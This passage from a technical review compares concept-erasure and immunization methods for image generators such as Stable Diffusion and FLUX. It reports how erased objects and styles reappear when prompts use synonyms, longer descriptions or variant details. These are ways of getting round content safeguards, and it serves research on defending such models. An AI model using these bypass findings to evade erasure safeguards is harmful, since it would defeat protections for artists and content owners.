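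| Unified Concept Editing | 13.5 | 23.2 | 98.5 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, version x | 26.9 | 31.6 | 97.3 |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, version u | 18.3 | 16.3 | 86.8 |
| MACE | 8.5 | 10.5 | 97.4 |

MACE blocked synonyms almost as well as the original names, although its training did not require a list of them. Unified Concept Editing, which Zheng and Yeh used to prepare models for MIMA, was less consistent. After it erased "automobile", the classifier recognized cars in 4.7% of pictures generated with that word but in 37.3% of those generated with synonyms. The version of Erased Stable Diffusion that handled synonyms better also did more damage to the other classes.

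Lu and colleagues combine the three results in a harmonic mean, so that two good results can't make up for a bad one. Success rates of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a harmonic mean of 25%. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) uses the same kind of mean to combine resistance to attack with image quality. An immunization test could combine its results for new pictures, new captions and permitted concepts in the same way.

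They tested synonyms mainly for objects, because artists rarely have exact ones. A description of an artist's style is less exact than a synonym, and many descriptions can fit the same artist. *EMMA* (2025), a later set of erasure tests, similarly criticizes the benchmark by Amara and colleagues because its short synonyms miss failures that appear with longer descriptions. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* that fixed sets of prompts can make a method's removal of a concept look more thorough than it is.

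Saha and colleagues tested whether erasing a broad class also removes its members. They erased each of 11 classes by name, then asked the models for objects in that class, with and without details such as size and colour. After "vehicle" was erased, requests for objects such as cars still produced pictures in which the classifier found a vehicle 92% to 95% of the time, depending on the erasure method, compared with 96% before. For seven of the 11 classes, the figure stayed above 80% with all six methods. Erasure worked best for indoor objects, where the figure fell from 86% to between 57% and 62%.

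Erasing a category's name therefore did little to remove its members. The tests covered objects, and styles may behave differently, but a developer should not expect erasing "Impressionism" to stop a model from imitating Monet's style. The movement's name may be useful as an extra caption, but the painters would still need to be listed.

Adding more details also made erased objects more likely to reappear. After Saha and colleagues erased individual objects, the models still drew the object or one of its variants in 23% to 35% of cases, compared with about 92% before erasure. In one example, every method removed "bird", but the models still drew a red bird.

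They also tried listing every variant of each object, 63 in all, such as "red couch" and "large couch". Erasing all of them at once still left recognizable couches and teddy bears in the sample pictures, while erasing them one after another worked much better. But for immunization, Zheng and Yeh found treating concepts in sequence unpromising. The two findings are compatible, since variants of one couch are much more alike than a car, a castle and a guitar. Seven Impressionists are somewhere in between in similarity, so we can't tell from either result whether treating them all at once or in sequence would work better.

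### Newer generators

Li and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022, for all their immunization tests on image generators. They used SDXL only to generate pictures. Abdalla and colleagues used the very similar version 1.5 for GIFT. There appears to be no published test of whether immunization on a newer generator withstands new pictures or captions.

Erasure methods have been tested on a wider range of generators. Saha and colleagues found similar results on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Li and colleagues' brain-inspired method reached the same average erasure rate, 96.8%, on Stable Diffusion 3 as on version 1.4. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* also includes tests on FLUX, a family of newer generators that use flow matching.

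*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) tested removing three object classes at once from FLUX.1 dev. Across ten groups, its method reduced recognition of the erased classes to between 0% and 7%, while accuracy for other objects ranged from 61% to 86%. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) tested the same generator with prompts that only imply an unwanted concept, and reports a better balance than earlier methods between removing the concept and preserving other abilities. This test is closer to the problem of unnamed styles, but it covers the model before anyone fine-tunes it.

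IMMA and MIMA would need changes before the tests could be repeated on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.1. Both methods rely on the separate cross-attention layers through which captions enter Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the other two models process the caption and picture together in shared attention layers. They also use larger text encoders, which handle long descriptions better, so an attacker might depend even less on the artist's name.
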